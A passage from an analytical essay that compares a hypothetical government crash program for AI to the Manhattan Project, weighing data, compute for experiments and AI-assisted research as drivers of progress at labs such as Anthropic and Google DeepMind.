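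Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The scores come from different test setups, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap.

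Much algorithmic progress may come from patient work on data rather than from clever ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collections of text and trained small models on the combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Many people can collect and filter text at the same time, so a crash program could probably speed up this work more easily than the invention of a new kind of model.

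Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, which may have hidden some of the gains from better models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. Such methods also make it harder to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute, since a company without a large cluster would gain little from them and might never notice that they work.

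### Computing power for experiments

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits with researchers using most of their computing to find out what works before the final training run.

The final training run can be a small part of an AI developer's computing costs. In a rough calculation using Berg and Ho's assumptions about chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about $660 million of hardware for 100 days. If the hardware lasts four years and makes up 80 percent of total costs, the run costs about $56 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost may be several times that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly all of that paid for other things, mainly serving customers and running experiments.

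A government could therefore help research more by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments than by making the final training run bigger. It could do this quickly, without building anything. But the companies would lose revenue, and the government would have to replace it if it wanted them to keep buying chips.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model of research speedup from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In the model, the pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of both people and AI systems.

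| Change | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| Twice the research compute | 1.4 times |
| Four times the research compute | 1.9 times |
| Four times the labor | 2.1 times |
| Four times both | 4 times |

The exponents are assumptions, but the pattern is plausible because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and without researchers there would be nothing worthwhile to run on the chips.

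Google DeepMind's experience also supports the importance of resources. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on its internal capability index, and that Google credited more compute and organizational investment. A crash program could supply both. Google did not say how much each contributed, and a company has little reason to tell its rivals which idea produced a gain.

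### When compute can do research

AI systems that do research could change the limit. Until recently, a government could buy more chips but could not hire many more first-rate AI researchers, just as Groves could not find more first-rate physicists. If a model can do a researcher's job, extra chips can run extra copies of it. Money could then speed up work that used to depend on scarce people, so f would rise. With the formula's figures, increasing f from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the speedup from about 1.3 to 2.5.

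AI already does much of the software engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March, its research staff guessed that the latest model had roughly quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the productivity gain.

A much lower outside estimate from about the same time, in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The two estimates can be consistent. If writing code used to take 43 percent of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, with everything else unchanged, the whole job would be 1.6 times as fast.

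The bottleneck has also moved at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it and staff have more new ideas than they can pursue. Copies of a model don't need months of training from senior colleagues, which removes one of Brooks's reasons for expecting newcomers to slow a project. But somebody still has to coordinate the copies and check their work.

Choosing what to try is a harder test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to propose the next step without knowing how the work had turned out. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's proposal to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time.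 So models were useful for catching mistakes but still far from replacing a good researcher's judgment.

Jaffe and Sherburn found a much stronger result a few months later in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and 24 recruited experts. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

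Chips for experiments are the scarce resource, and getting 2.3 times as much from each one is like having 2.3 times as many. In Greenblatt's model, that would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. The test was also demanding, because it compared the AI model with the best of the experts. But it covered only eight tasks, and somebody had already decided they were worth doing. When Epoch AI gave models its own research work in November, the models reused old ideas and settled for their first attempt. So models may still be worse than experts at deciding which project to work on, even if they are now better at choosing the next experiment.

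The evidence on whole companies is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The safety report deserves more weight because it describes measurements rather than an impression. The situation may also have changed during that month, as Google's models were improving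 quickly.

METR estimated in November that research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks AI's direct share is less than half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for them, so part of the acceleration comes from the chips. Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If its research compute grew as fast, then in his model that alone would make progress 1.9 times as fast.

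On LessWrong, nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's progress to speed up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. That would explain both changes with one cause, although Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its progress sped up.

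If Tadepalli is right, AI systems that do research make compute more valuable, so a government that controls a lot of compute could speed up research more than it could have a few years ago. Companies are already buying chips for the same purpose.

### What resembles Oak Ridge

Chip factories, power plants and data centers are the closest match to the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. Engineers know how to build them, thousands of people can work on them at once, and legal priority can get these projects scarce equipment. But Oak Ridge was on the critical path because nobody had enough enriched uranium for even one bomb. AI companies already have enough chips to train a frontier model many times over, so more construction mostly lets them run more experiments and serve more customers.

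Experiments partly resemble the physical engineering of the Manhattan Project. A government could pay for more of them and run many at once, as Groves did with his methods of making fuel, but trial runs for a much larger model have to be done in sequence. Deciding what to test and working out why it failed is more like the work at Los Alamos, where extra money made little difference. That could change if AI systems become good enough to do this work, because a government could then get more research by buying more chips. By Google's own account, its research had not reached that point in October 2026.
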